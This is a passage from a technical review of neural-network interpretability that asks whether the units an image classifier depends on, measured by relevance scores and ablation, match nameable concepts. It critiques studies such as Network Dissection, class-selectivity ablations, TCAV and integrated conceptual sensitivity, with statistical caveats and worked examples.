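For unrelated rankings, the standard error of $\rho$ is $1/\sqrt{n-1}$. That is 0.13 in a layer of 64 units and 0.04 in a layer of 512, so a correlation of 0.15 could easily be chance in the narrow layer but is unlikely to be in the wide one. Over 300 combinations of layer and class, about 15 correlations between unrelated rankings would pass the usual 5% significance test by chance. A study should therefore report all the correlations, not just the significant ones. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) is a good example of the format. It tested whether the contrast in a unit's activation maps predicts how interpretable the unit is, and reported the full range of rank correlations across networks, from $-0.24$ to 0.14.

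Rank correlation can hide strong agreement among the few units that detect a concept. Freiesleben notes that only a small fraction of units in a ResNet have an IoU above 0.04 with any concept. Most units will have an IoU near zero with "vase", so their order is largely noise. This noise can also distort a comparison of top lists, because a list of ten may contain two vase detectors and eight units that happen to come next. Reporting the overlap at several list lengths, each with its chance level, would complement the correlation.

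Shuffling the labels would test whether the agreement depends on the concept. With ten classes, one can compare the relevance ranking for each class with the IoU rankings for all ten, which gives 10 matching pairs and 90 mismatched ones. If the relevance ranking for "cat" agrees equally well with the IoU rankings for "cat" and "bus", the agreement comes from general properties of the units, such as how active they are. The preprint's data would have been enough for this test.

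A similar control is useful for the concept scores. *Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition* (2023), which introduced INVERT, compared the IoUs of the best labels with those of random labels for the last block of a ResNet18 scene classifier, and the random labels had much lower IoUs. But the best labels were not always coherent. One unit had high IoUs with "nursery", "cradle" and "attic", which don't look much alike. *ConceptTracer* (2026), an interactive tool for exploring neurons and concepts, gives p-values for each neuron-concept pair. These would help separate real detectors from chance matches before anyone compares the concept scores with relevance.

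Randomising the layers above the units would show how much agreement the shared masks create, because it changes the relevance scores but not the concept scores. If relevance and IoU correlate at 0.5 in the trained network and 0.45 in the randomised one, training those layers accounts for very little of the agreement. Two simpler precautions are to keep the signs of the relevance scores and to calculate relevance over the whole image. Using separate halves of the images for IoU and relevance would also remove the chance errors that the two scores share.

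Finally, an analysis should take account of how active each unit is on the object. If $x$ is relevance, $y$ is concept score and $z$ is activity, the partial correlation is

$$r_{xy\cdot z} = \frac{r_{xy} - r_{xz}r_{yz}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{xz}^2)(1-r_{yz}^2)}}.$$

Suppose relevance and concept score correlate at 0.4, relevance and activity at 0.7, and concept score and activity at 0.5. The partial correlation between relevance and concept score, controlling for activity, is only 0.08. This adjustment tests only whether the network relies more on units that match a concept than on other equally active units. It doesn't show that the original correlation was false, since being active on boats is part of what makes a unit a boat detector.

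### Related comparisons up to 2026

As of October 2026, nobody seems to have published a replication of the preprint or a similar comparison with these controls. The most similar studies relate concepts to importance in other ways.

Some researchers combine the two kinds of score without testing whether they agree. *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (2022) labels filters with Network Dissection, then averages the relevance of the filters that share a label. Averaging matters because Network Dissection assigns many more filters to some concepts than to others. This shows which labels carry the most relevance per filter for a prediction, but it takes the labels as given and doesn't test whether well-matched filters are more relevant than poorly matched ones.

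Pruning experiments compare concepts with accuracy at the level of a whole network. *Dissecting Pruned Neural Networks* (2019) removed increasing shares of a network's parameters and counted the units that still matched a Broden concept. The count barely changed until more than 90% of the parameters were gone, when accuracy also began to fall. *Do Sparse Subnetworks Exhibit Cognitively Aligned Attention?* (2025) used CRAFT, a method that extracts concepts from a network's activations, and found earlier damage for the class "parachute". The concepts remained mostly coherent after 10–20% pruning, but from 30% onwards they increasingly mixed parachutes with unrelated textures and water scenes.

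The two results are hard to compare, since one is a count of matches across a large collection and the other is a description of the main concepts of a single class. A decline in both concept matches and accuracy could also have two explanations. The units that match concepts may be responsible for much of the network's accuracy, or pruning may damage all units alike, so that the matches disappear even though those units contributed little.

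*Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) evaluates explanations of individual units with ablation scoring, which replaces a unit's real activations with those predicted from its explanation and measures how well this preserves the network's output. A score of 0 means the explanation does no better than the unit's average activation, and 1 means it does as well as the real activations. For units in the last block of ResNet-50, existing methods averaged at most 0.02. The paper's best method, which describes a unit as a weighted sum of several concepts, averaged 0.073.

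Current explanations therefore capture very little of what these units contribute to the output. But the ablation score rose roughly as the square of the correlation between predicted and real activations, so better descriptions of a unit's activity also preserved more of its effect. Both measures assess the quality of an explanation, so this relationship doesn't show whether the units with the best explanations matter most to the network.

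## Whether the units a network depends on match concepts

Researchers can use ablation to compare units' importance with the concepts they match, without computing relevance scores. They switch units off and check whether the network's performance drops more when those units match a nameable concept. Early results seemed to conflict, largely because some researchers measured the drop over all classes together and others measured it class by class.

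### Selective units and overall accuracy

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested class selectivity, which measures how strongly a unit prefers one class. They averaged each unit's activation over its positions and over the test images of each class. If $\mu_{\max}$ is the highest of these class averages and $\mu_{-\max}$ is the mean activation over all the other classes, then

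$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{-\max}}.$$

A unit that is equally active on every class scores 0, and a unit that is active on only one class scores 1.

"On the importance of single directions for generalization" examined three networks: a fully connected one for handwritten digits, an 11-layer convolutional network for CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and a 50-layer residual network for ImageNet. It switched off one unit at a time and compared the rise in prediction error on test images with the unit's class selectivity, which is how much more strongly the unit responds to one class than to the others. The rank correlation was 0.095 in the digit network and −0.428 in the CIFAR-10 network, where switching off a selective unit tended to raise the error less than switching off an unselective one. In the ImageNet network, selective units were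 no more important than the others.

The correlation of −0.428 combines all the layers, which probably exaggerates the relationship, because selectivity rises with depth while removing a unit does more damage in early layers. When Morcos and colleagues calculated it for each layer separately, most of the negative relationship came from the early layers and the later layers showed none.

Their choice of replacement value may also matter. They set removed units to zero because replacing units with their average activation did more damage in the CIFAR-10 networks. Ghorbani and Zou instead used the average, to avoid disturbing the next layer. Zero may be less disruptive because a ReLU unit often outputs zero anyway but rarely outputs the same positive value at every position.

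Class selectivity is not a concept score. Suppose a wheel unit is equally active on $k$ of a network's $C$ classes and silent on the rest. Its selectivity is

$$\frac{C - k}{C + k - 2}.$$

A perfect wheel detector has a class selectivity of 0.38 in a ten-class network where five classes have wheels, and 0.91 in a 1,000-class network where 50 do. The first score makes it look unselective, while the second is not far below that of a unit that responds to a single class. A highly selective unit also may not match any concept, since it could respond to a texture that nobody has named and that occurs in just one class.

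Morcos and colleagues acknowledge that they measured selectivity for classes, not features, and that their results may not generalise. Chen and colleagues cite the work as finding that interpretable neurons are no more important than less interpretable ones, which goes beyond what the study tested.

*Network Dissection* had earlier found that networks with more concept-matching units performed better on a second dataset, of human actions. Morcos and colleagues object that it counted the absolute number of such units. A larger network would have more of them even if the proportion stayed the same, and its size could also explain its better performance.

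### Damage to particular classes

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, accepted the finding about overall accuracy but argued that an average over all classes hides what a unit does. They trained AlexNet and ResNet18 on ImageNet and on Places, a collection of photographs in 365 scene classes. One unit in AlexNet's last convolutional layer responds to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy on Places only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but lowered accuracy on "youth hostel" by 23 points and on "bedroom" by 15. Averaged over all 365 classes, those two losses lower overall accuracy by 0.1 points.

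Another unit responds to waterfalls, and removing it lowered accuracy on the class "waterfall" by 50 points. For more than half of the units in that layer, removing each one individually lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points, though it never lowered overall accuracy by as much as 1 point.

The largest of 365 changes would tend to look big even if removing a unit only shuffled predictions at random, so this result needs a control. Zhou and colleagues randomly rotated the layer's activations, set one rotated coordinate to zero and rotated the result back. Removing a random direction did less damage to the worst-hit class than removing a real unit. The units therefore carry class-specific information that an arbitrary mixture of units does not.

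They also removed units one by one, always choosing the unit whose removal hurt a given class most. On average, the class lost about 28 points after five removals and more than 40 after ten, while removing random units made almost no difference. They apparently chose the units and measured the damage on the same validation images, which would exaggerate the effect somewhat, but hardly enough to explain a gap this large.

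They then compared the damage with four properties of each unit in the Places version of AlexNet. Class correlation is the correlation between a unit's activation and the predicted probability of a class. The L1 norm is the sum of the absolute values of the unit's incoming weights. For the first three properties, they used the highest value over all classes or concepts. The table shows how the damage changes as each property increases.

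| Property of the unit | Damage to overall accuracy | Damage to the worst-hit class |
|---|---|---|
| Class selectivity | Smaller | Clearly greater |
| Class correlation | Smaller | Clearly greater |
| IoU with the best-matching concept | Smaller | Greater, but less strongly |
| L1 norm of the weights | Greater | Greater |

The row for IoU is the most relevant here, and it shows that units that match a concept well matter less to the network as a whole but more to some class. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the link with the worst-hit class is weaker for IoU than for selectivity because concept detectors contribute to many classes. That is plausible, since a concept such as a bed appears in bedrooms, hostels and hotel rooms. But the figures seem to pool units from different layers. If so, depth could again explain some of the pattern for overall accuracy, because IoU also tends to rise with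 depth.

The L1 norm does well on both measures, which is a little surprising because, like the gradient, it depends on an arbitrary choice of scale that doesn't affect the network's output. The result must therefore depend on how training sets the scale of the weights. Chen and colleagues looked at individual weights instead of whole units and found a looser relationship between size and impact. About a third of the weights in the largest tenth had minimal impact when changed, and most of the damage that retraining could not repair came from changing weights in a narrow band around the top 0.1%.

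A unit's concepts also help to predict which class its removal damages most. Zhou and colleagues trained five copies of AlexNet from different random starting points. They fitted a simple classifier to the units of three copies, using each unit's IoU with every concept to predict this class, and tested it on the units of the other two. It was right for 38.67% of the units, compared with 38.28% for a classifier based on class correlations and 38.08% for one based on class selectivity.

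Zhou and colleagues say that the concept scores outperformed the other two, but the leads amount to two or three of the 512 units in two copies of AlexNet's last convolutional layer. All three classifiers did far better than a uniform guess among 365 classes, which would be right 0.27% of the time, and this is more informative than the gaps between them. Always guessing the most commonly damaged class would beat a uniform guess, but Zhou and colleagues don't report by how much.

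They also trained AlexNet with dropout in its last convolutional layer, switching off a random half of the units in each training batch so that the network could rely less on single units. In the resulting network, removing any one of these units did much less damage to the class it affected most, and far fewer of the units matched a concept. Dropout could have caused each change separately, so the result doesn't prove that one depends on the other.

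### Twenty units for each scene

Bau and colleagues applied the class-by-class approach to VGG-16 trained on Places, focusing on the 512 units of its last convolutional layer. They measured a unit's importance to a class by how much accuracy on that class dropped when they removed the unit. The drop is negative for a unit that works against the class, so such a unit ranks at the bottom.

They use balanced accuracy, which averages the share of the class's images that the network recognises and the share of other images that it excludes. A network that called every picture a ski resort would score only 50%, so this measure avoids the weakness of the lemon test by Lundstrom and colleagues.

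| Units removed | Accuracy on "ski resort" | Accuracy over all 365 classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| 4 most important | 64.0% | Not given |
| 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| 492 least important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

Chance is 50% in the middle column and 0.27% in the last. A score near 50% in the middle column means that the network has more or less stopped using the label "ski resort", not that it is choosing labels at random. If it almost never applies that label to other scenes, a balanced accuracy of 81.4% means that it recognises about 63% of ski resorts, and 53.5% means about 7%.

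Across the 365 classes, removing the 20 most important units for a class reduced its balanced accuracy to 53.0% on average, while removing the other 492 lowered it by only 3.6 points. Bau and colleagues ranked the units on training images and measured the drop in accuracy on separate validation images, so the result is not due to choosing units that happened to matter for the validation images.

This is strong evidence that about 4% of the layer is both necessary and nearly sufficient for recognising a class. Removing the 20 ski-resort units lowered accuracy over all classes by only 0.7 points, so they are not simply units that every class needs.

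However, the experiment ranks units by how much removing them reduces the network's accuracy, and the results would be the same if none of the units matched a concept. The evidence about concepts comes from looking at what the important units detect. For ski resorts, the top four units respond to snow, mountains, houses and trees. This is persuasive, but it covers only one class.

Bau and colleagues also examined adversarial attacks, which change an image too slightly to see but make the network misclassify it. An attack that made the network classify a ski resort as a bedroom lowered the activity of the top four ski-resort units and raised that of units for beds, heads and sofas. Over 1,000 attacked images, the units that changed most were those important to the original class or the target class. The attack method uses no information about concepts, so this is separate evidence for the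 ablation ranking. However, any successful attack must alter units that influence the output, so the result supports the ranking more than it supports the units' concept labels.

Ranking units by concept score and then removing the highest-ranked ones would test the labels more directly. Bau and colleagues did this in a network that generates pictures of churches. When they removed the 20 units in one layer with the highest IoU for "tree", the area covered by trees in 10,000 generated pictures fell by 53.3%, while buildings stayed the same. In a generator, however, a high IoU already means that a unit's activity coincides with trees in the output. In a classifier, the trees are in the input, and later layers may not use a unit that detects them.

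### Units that matter to many scenes

For the scene classifier, Bau and colleagues compared importance with IoU across the whole layer. They listed the four most important units for each class and counted how many lists each unit was on. The 365 lists have 1,460 places in total, so a unit is on about three lists on average. Units on many lists had higher IoUs than units on one list or none. They report no correlation coefficient in the text.

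This evidence is among the closest to a comparison of relevance and concept scores, because it measures dependence by intervention and covers every unit in the layer. But the count measures how many classes a unit matters to, not how much it matters. A unit that ranks fourth for ten classes appears on ten lists, so it has a higher count than a unit that is essential to one class and appears only on that class's list.

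The size of concepts could produce the same pattern. Bau and colleagues treat the top 1% of a unit's activations as active and measure IoU on images spread evenly over the 365 classes. Suppose an object fills a tenth of every picture in one class and appears nowhere else. It takes up 0.027% of all pixels, so even a unit that is active over the whole object has an IoU of at most 0.027, below the cut-off of 0.04. If the same object appeared in ten classes, the limit would be 0.27. Detectors of objects found in only one kind of scene would therefore have low IoUs and be important to few classes, even if they were as easy to interpret as the others.

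Units that rarely respond to anything could also contribute to the correlation, because they would be important to no class and would probably match no concept. Leaving them out, and comparing units whose best concepts cover similar areas, would show how much of the correlation remains.

The IoU also measures how well a unit matches its best concept, regardless of the class being predicted. A unit labelled "snow" might matter for classifying "ski resort" because it responds to snow, or because it responds more weakly to something else in the same pictures. The correlation can't distinguish these cases, so it doesn't show that the network uses the unit for the concept in its label.

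### Accuracy while a unit is active

Mu and Andreas measured the network's accuracy on only the inputs that activate each unit strongly, without removing anything. In the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 scene classifier, this accuracy correlated at 0.31 with the IoU of the unit's best formula of up to ten concepts. The correlation rose as they allowed longer formulas.

They repeated the analysis on a network for natural language inference, which reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. There the correlation was −0.60, so the network made more mistakes when its well-explained neurons were active.

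Mu and Andreas attribute the difference to the available concepts. For scenes, the concepts are objects and parts that people annotated because they help to describe a scene. For sentences, they are single words, parts of speech and the amount of overlap between the two sentences. These are too simple for the task, so a neuron that closely matches one of them is likely to be a crude shortcut. For example, one neuron is active when the first sentence contains "man" and the second does not. Its activity makes the network more likely to answer "contradiction", which can be wrong.

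Neither correlation shows whether the network depends on well-explained units, because accuracy while a unit is active depends on which inputs activate it. Suppose a classifier is right about 80% of scenes that contain a bed and 50% of the rest. Its accuracy while a perfect bed detector is active would then be 80%, even if every weight leading out of that unit were zero. Conversely, a unit could raise accuracy on difficult images from 10% to 40% and still rank near the bottom. Measuring dependence would require comparing accuracy on the same images with the unit on and off.

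The correlation of 0.31 may therefore mean only that scenes with distinctive, nameable objects are easier to classify, and it accounts for only about 10% of the variation between units. Mu and Andreas also changed predictions by pasting image patches or words into an input to activate particular neurons. But this changes the activations of many other neurons too, so it is weaker evidence about one neuron than ablation would be.

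### Selectivity as a by-product of training

Ablation has a further limitation, as Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, point out. It shows what happens when a trained network loses a unit that it developed with, but not whether the network needed to learn units of that kind. They tested this by adding a term to the training objective that rewards or penalises the average class selectivity of the units:

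$$\text{loss} = \text{prediction error} - \alpha \cdot \text{mean selectivity}.$$

A negative $\alpha$ discourages selectivity and a positive one encourages it. They trained 20 networks for each setting. For ResNet18 on Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, $\alpha = -1$ lowered mean selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 and raised accuracy from 51.57% to 53.60%. With $\alpha = -3$, selectivity fell to 0.12 and accuracy was about the same as without the extra term. Encouraging selectivity lowered accuracy even at the smallest positive $\alpha$ they tried, and at $\alpha = 5$ accuracy fell to about 25%.

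A network could evade the penalty by spreading the same selectivity over several units. To check for this, Leavitt and Morcos searched for the weighted combinations of units with the highest selectivity. These also became less selective as the penalty grew, so the networks had found a different solution rather than spreading the selectivity out. This makes a strong case that convolutional classifiers don't need units that prefer one class as strongly as the units they normally learn.

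This result is weak evidence about concepts, though, because a penalty on class selectivity could encourage units for wheels or fur, which many classes share, and so leave a network with just as many concept detectors. Leavitt and Morcos did not measure concept scores. They do cite a 2018 study by Ukita, which found that removing units tuned to the orientation of edges did more damage than removing less tuned ones. A network's dependence on selective units apparently varies with what those units are selective for.

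It is odd that networks learn class-selective units if they can do without them. Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, tracked selectivity in ResNet-50 as it trained on ImageNet. Selectivity rose sharply during the first epoch (one pass through the training images). In the early and middle layers it then fell within three to five epochs and levelled off, while in the last group of layers it stayed high.

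Ranadive and colleagues removed units in order of selectivity at different stages of training. In the early and middle layers, this did more damage in the first epochs than later, although removing random units was worse at every stage. Penalising selectivity from the start of training reduced the network's final accuracy, but penalising it from the fifth epoch onwards made little difference. They conclude that the selective units in these layers are left over from an early phase when they helped the network learn.

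Throughout training, removing selective units from the last group of layers did more damage than removing random ones. This seems to conflict with Morcos and colleagues' finding that selectivity and importance were unrelated in later layers. But they removed one unit at a time, so units that prefer the same class could have substituted for each other. According to Leavitt and Morcos, a 2018 study by Amjad and colleagues had already found this difference between removing units one at a time and removing them together.

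The results for early and late layers therefore need separate treatment. The strongest evidence that important units match concepts comes from the last convolutional layers of AlexNet and VGG-16. There is no good reason to expect such a match in early layers, where class-selective units may be leftovers and many units respond to patterns that have no name.

### What could carry over to relevance scores

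A relevance score is for one class, so the class-by-class ablations are a better guide to it than the overall accuracy that Morcos and colleagues measured. Overall accuracy is closer to an average over classes, in which the bed unit's large contribution to "bedroom" would almost disappear.

Bau and colleagues found that a few units support each class. Gradient times activation would probably show the same pattern, since it closely predicted the effect of removing single filters in GoogLeNet. The match would not be exact, because removing a unit changes accuracy only when it changes a prediction. If a unit adds 3 to the score for "ski resort" on images where that class leads by 10, it has high relevance but no effect on accuracy. A unit that adds 0.5 to the score on many borderline images could have low relevance but a large effect on accuracy.

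Conductance might be more strongly related to IoU than ablation is. In the layer that Bau and colleagues studied, several concepts, including "airplane" and "head", match more than one unit. If units that match the same concept are interchangeable, ablation underrates the importance of these well-labeled units, but conductance may not. If poorly matched units have more substitutes, however, switching to conductance would weaken the relationship. A simple test would be to repeat the count of top-four lists with conductance in place of ablation.

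The correlations from Mu and Andreas don't establish whether the units a network depends on match concepts, because accuracy while a unit is active doesn't depend on whether the unit contributes to the prediction. The training experiments don't establish this either, because a network may rely heavily on its boat unit even if another network could learn to recognise harbours without one.

Xuanyuan, Barbiero and colleagues (2022) used a measure close to a relevance score in *Global Concept-Based Interpretability for Graph Neural Networks via Neuron Analysis*, a study of networks that classify structures such as molecules instead of images. They had found ablation uninformative because many neurons duplicated each other, so they multiplied each neuron's total activation by its weight to each class and took the variance of the products over the classes. Since the layer above is linear, each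 product is the neuron's contribution to a class score, as in the "harbour" example. With two classes, the variance is proportional to the squared difference between the two contributions.

Xuanyuan and colleagues compared the importance of neurons with a concept score based on IoU, using ten networks for each dataset. In networks that classify molecules and online discussions, the most important neurons had middling concept scores of around 0.5, and there was no negative correlation between importance and concept score. They take this to suggest that the most important neurons are harder to summarise. However, most neurons scored near 0.5, so the most important ones would probably do so even if the two measures were unrelated.

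They also found neurons like the sky unit in a network that sorts film collaborations into romance and action. These neurons accurately detected a person with many connections but had positive weights to both genres, so they did little to distinguish the genres.

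## Attribution aimed at a concept

The comparisons so far give each unit two numbers, one for its importance and one for how well it matches a concept. Several methods instead produce a single number for how much a concept contributes to a prediction, such as how much stripes contribute to the prediction "zebra". Many of them describe a concept as a direction in the activations of a whole layer, so the concept can be spread over many units.

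### Concept activation vectors

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced the best-known of these methods, testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV). The user supplies example pictures of a concept, sometimes as few as 30, and a set of random pictures. The method then has four steps:

1. Run both sets through the network and record the activations of one layer.
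2. Train a linear classifier to tell the two sets of activations apart. The concept activation vector $v$ has length 1 and points towards the concept, at right angles to the classifier's boundary.
3. For each image $x$ of a class, calculate how fast the class score rises as the activations move in the direction of $v$:

$$D(x) = \nabla g(h(x))\cdot v = \sum_j \frac{\partial g}{\partial h_j}\, v_j.$$

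4. Count the share of the images for which $D(x)$ is positive. This share is the TCAV score.

The sum in step 3 combines the two kinds of score. The gradient $\partial g/\partial h_j$ is a simple relevance score for neuron $j$, and $v_j$ is the weight of that neuron's activity as evidence for the concept. $D$ is large when the neurons that indicate the concept also raise the class score.

For example, suppose a layer has two neurons and the vector for "striped" is $(0.8, 0.6)$. The invented gradients of the "zebra" score on four photographs of zebras are:

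| Photograph | Gradient | $D$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $(2, 1)$ | 2.2 |
| 2 | $(1, -1)$ | 0.2 |
| 3 | $(-1, 2)$ | 0.4 |
| 4 | $(0.5, -1)$ | −0.2 |

Three of the four values are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.75. It would still be 0.75 if every gradient were a hundred times smaller.

Kim and colleagues tested TCAV on four networks trained to recognise zebras, cabs and cucumbers in photographs with captions. The captions were more reliable for some networks than for others. Each network's accuracy on photographs without captions showed how much it relied on the picture, and the TCAV scores closely matched this accuracy. In a separate test, 50 people looked at maps of important pixels and judged whether the picture or the caption mattered more. They were right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

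Schrouff, Baur and colleagues (2021), in *Best of both worlds*, found that TCAV can indicate that a network uses a concept when it doesn't. They trained a small fully connected network to tell vertical bars from horizontal ones. The bars were red or green, but colour was unrelated to the answer, and the network reached 100% accuracy on test images. The TCAV scores for colour were still significant in two of the three layers. The values of $D$ for colour were small, but TCAV counts only their signs.

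The significance test doesn't fully solve this. Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure, typically 500 times with different random pictures, and check whether the average score differs from 0.5. But if the network is linear above the layer, the gradient is the same for every image, so any vector that isn't at right angles to it scores exactly 0 or 1. Repetition then helps only if the vectors for an irrelevant concept score 0 and 1 about equally often. Schrouff and colleagues found that scores for irrelevant concepts were typically near 0 or 1.

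The classifier in step 2 can also produce a misleading direction. In the earlier example of two units with activations $\alpha + \beta$ and $\beta$, a classifier needs weights proportional to $(1, -1)$ to separate the concept, $\alpha$, from the unrelated variation, $\beta$. Suppose the class score is $\beta$, which doesn't depend on the concept. Its gradient is $(0, 1)$, and $D$ is about −0.71 on every image. TCAV would give a score of 0, as if the concept always lowered the class score.

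A simple alternative is to subtract the average activations on the random pictures from those on the concept pictures. If $\beta$ has the same average in both sets, this gives the direction $(1, 0)$, and $D$ is correctly zero. *ConEx* (2026) and *Visual-TCAV* (De Santis, Campi and colleagues, 2024) both use this difference, citing evidence from 2019 that it is more stable than a fitted classifier.

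### Integrating along a path

Schrouff and colleagues replace the gradient at the image with an integral. If $h'$ is the baseline activation, their integrated conceptual sensitivity (ICS) is

$$\mathrm{ICS} = \big[(h(x) - h')\cdot v\big]\int_0^1 \nabla g\big(h' + t\,(h(x) - h')\big)\cdot v\; dt.$$

The first factor is how far the activations move towards the concept between the baseline and the image. The second is the average gradient in the concept's direction along the path. If $v$ points along the axis of a single neuron, the formula reduces to integrated gradients for that neuron, computed along a straight line in the hidden layer rather than the curve that conductance follows.

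If there were as many concept vectors as neurons in the layer, all at right angles to each other, the ICS scores would add up to $g(h(x)) - g(h')$. Concepts that people choose rarely meet these conditions. "Striped" and "zebra" overlap, for instance, so the same contribution can count towards both. Schrouff and colleagues say that ICS doesn't satisfy completeness.

In the last layer of a two-class network, with a baseline where the predicted probability $P$ is 0.5, ICS has a simple form:

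$$\mathrm{ICS} = \cos^2\theta\,(P - 0.5),$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the concept vector and the weights of the class. A concept at 60° to the class weights gets a quarter of the change in probability. Because of the square, reversing the concept vector doesn't change the score. A positive ICS for "striped" could therefore mean that a lack of stripes supported the prediction.

Another baseline $h'$ is the image's own activations, shifted along $v$ until they contain less of the concept or none. ICS then equals $g(h(x)) - g(h')$, so no integral is needed. This ablates a direction instead of a unit, and it has the same weakness as unit ablation when other directions carry similar information. *Robust Semantic Interpretability* (2021) also moves the activations along a concept vector to capture non-linear effects that a single gradient misses.

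In the network for bars, ICS was close to zero for colour and about 50% or −50% for orientation. In an ImageNet classifier, TCAV gave the ball, the hoop, the floor and the players' jerseys the maximum score of 1 for the class "basketball", while ICS ranked the ball first and the hoop second. TCAV scores were also high for perceived gender and race, at 0.85 and 0.91, but the ICS scores for these two concepts were no different from those of vectors trained on shuffled labels. Schrouff and colleagues rightly say that this result doesn't prove the network is unbiased.

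ICS needs enough example pictures to find a reliable direction. For the bars, reducing the number of examples per dimension of the layer from 30 to 0.1 cut the difference in score between relevant and irrelevant concepts from 45% to 15%. Wide convolutional layers have many dimensions, so they need more examples.

Schrouff and colleagues also asked 78 machine-learning researchers and practitioners to predict whether a network would label each of 40 pictures "zebra". Their accuracy was 69% with no explanation, 65% with average concept scores for the class, and 82% when they also saw the ICS scores for each picture. The ICS scores improved predictions overall but helped little on pictures that the network got wrong.

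### Multiplying the two scores

De Santis and colleagues make the combination explicit, with one concept weight and one set of attributions for each unit. The concept weight $p_i$ of unit $i$ comes from the difference in average activations, averaged over positions. The attributions come from integrated gradients along a straight line from zero activation in the hidden layer. De Santis and colleagues set negative values to zero, rescale both quantities, and calculate

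$$A = \sum_q M(q)\sum_i p_i\, G_i(q),$$

where $G_i(q)$ is the attribution to unit $i$ at position $q$ and $M(q)$, between 0 and 1, is how strongly the concept appears there.

In the "harbour" example, the positive attributions are 4 for the ripple unit and 3 for the boat unit. If "harbour" is the top class, the method rescales them to add up to 1, which gives 0.57 and 0.43. Suppose both units lie inside the mask and the weights for "boat" are 1 for the boat unit and 0.5 for the ripple unit, since waves often surround boats. "Boat" then gets $0.43 + 0.29 = 0.71$, after rounding. If the weights are reversed for "water", it gets 0.79. The two scores add up to 150% of the total, so we can't read them as shares of the prediction, and De Santis and colleagues warn against adding them. "Snow" gets nothing from the snow unit, although snow counts against "harbour".

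To test the method, De Santis and colleagues trained five small networks on pictures of cucumbers, taxis and zebras. The share of training pictures with an added coloured letter varied by network, from none to all. They tested the networks on pictures with the wrong letters, where accuracy falls if a network relies on the letter. The method's attributions largely agreed with the accuracy results. TCAV gave high scores to both objects and letters in most of the networks trained with letters, even where the accuracy results showed that one mattered much more than the other.

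This result is less favourable to TCAV than the caption experiment because the sign of an effect is enough to distinguish a concept that helps the class from one that works against it, but not to rank two concepts that both help.

### Relevance as a signature of the class

In *Choose Your Neuron*, Selvaraju, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2018) start with relevance and look for concepts that predict it. They define a unit's importance as the gradient of the class score averaged over the unit's positions. For 10,000 animal photographs, they ranked the units in the last convolutional layer of VGG-16 by importance. On average, the rankings correlated at 0.817 for images of the same class and 0.076 for images of different classes.

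One could therefore often tell the class from the ranking. But the ranking may depend more on the output than on the picture. If the network were linear above the layer, the gradients for "harbour" would be identical for every photograph, including photographs of cats. Selvaraju and colleagues suggest a similar explanation. Networks with ReLU are linear within regions, and two images of the same class are more likely to fall in the same region. A score that includes activation, such as conductance, would probably vary more within a class.

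The low correlation between classes limits how well any single ranking of units can match relevance. If the relevance rankings for $K$ classes have an average correlation of $c$ with each other, then the average correlation of one fixed ranking with all of them is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{1 + (K-1)\,c}{K}}.$$

With $c = 0.076$ and 40 classes, the limit is 0.31. A ranking of units by their best IoU with any concept is fixed in this sense, because it doesn't depend on the class. It could therefore agree only weakly with relevance to individual classes, even if well-matched units accounted for most of the relevance in every class. This limit doesn't apply to concept scores chosen separately for each class.

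Selvaraju and colleagues then trained a linear mapping from human descriptions of a class to its importance scores. The descriptions use 85 attributes for animals and 312 for a bird dataset. For classes held out from training, the predicted and actual importance rankings correlated at 0.2 to 0.5 on average. The lower end is not impressive, because always predicting the average ranking of the other classes would already give about 0.24 if the correlations of 0.817 and 0.076 apply here too. The upper end suggests that the attributes carry information about which units matter.

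The mapping is good enough to build new classifiers. Selvaraju and colleagues predicted the importance scores for an animal the network had never been trained on, then adjusted the weights of a new output until its gradients matched those scores. On animals added this way, VGG-16 was 35.3% accurate when choosing among 50 species, compared with 2% for guessing.

They also trained the reverse mapping, from importance to attributes, and used it to name units. The name describes what the classes that depend on a unit have in common, which may not be what activates the unit. If most striped animals in the collection also have hooves, a hoof detector could be named "stripes". Names derived from importance also can't provide independent evidence that important units match concepts.

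### Hierarchies and selected units

In *HINT*, Wang, Lee and Qi (2022) use relevance to decide where to look for a concept. Their concepts come from WordNet, a database of word meanings that places "husky" under "canine", "mammal" and "animal". They calculate gradients at a hidden layer, combine them into one value per position, and keep the positions above half the maximum. They then train a linear classifier to separate these positions from those for other concepts and the background, and use Shapley values to measure how much each unit contributes to the classifier.

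In a late layer of VGG-19, unit 445 contributed most to "animal", "vertebrate", "mammal" and "carnivore", although the training labels covered only narrower classes such as "husky". Unit 199 contributed to both "bird" and "car", and the classifier for "bird" also responded to car wheels. The concept hierarchy therefore helps to distinguish a unit that responds to a broad concept from one that responds to unrelated things.

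As in the feature-selection test of conductance, the final score measures a unit's contribution to a new classifier rather than to the network's prediction. Wang and colleagues check their scores by using the highest-scoring units to locate objects. With 20 units, those chosen by Shapley value located objects better than randomly chosen ones, which confirms only that the units carry information about the concept.

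Concept relevance propagation, the method in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, keeps the connection to the output. It passes relevance down from a class score, as layer-wise relevance propagation does, but at a chosen layer it keeps only the relevance of selected units. In the "harbour" example, keeping only the boat unit would leave a relevance of 3 to pass down to the pixels. The map shows which pixels supported "harbour" through the boat unit, much like one column of the conductance table. By contrast, *OPTIMUS-Prime* (2026) integrates gradients from a concept's activation back to the pixels, which shows where the concept was detected, whether or not it affected the class.

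Here each selected unit stands for a concept, and a person still has to work out which one. If a unit labelled "boat" also responds to cars, its map is correct for the unit but misleading under that label.

### Relevance to what another unit detects

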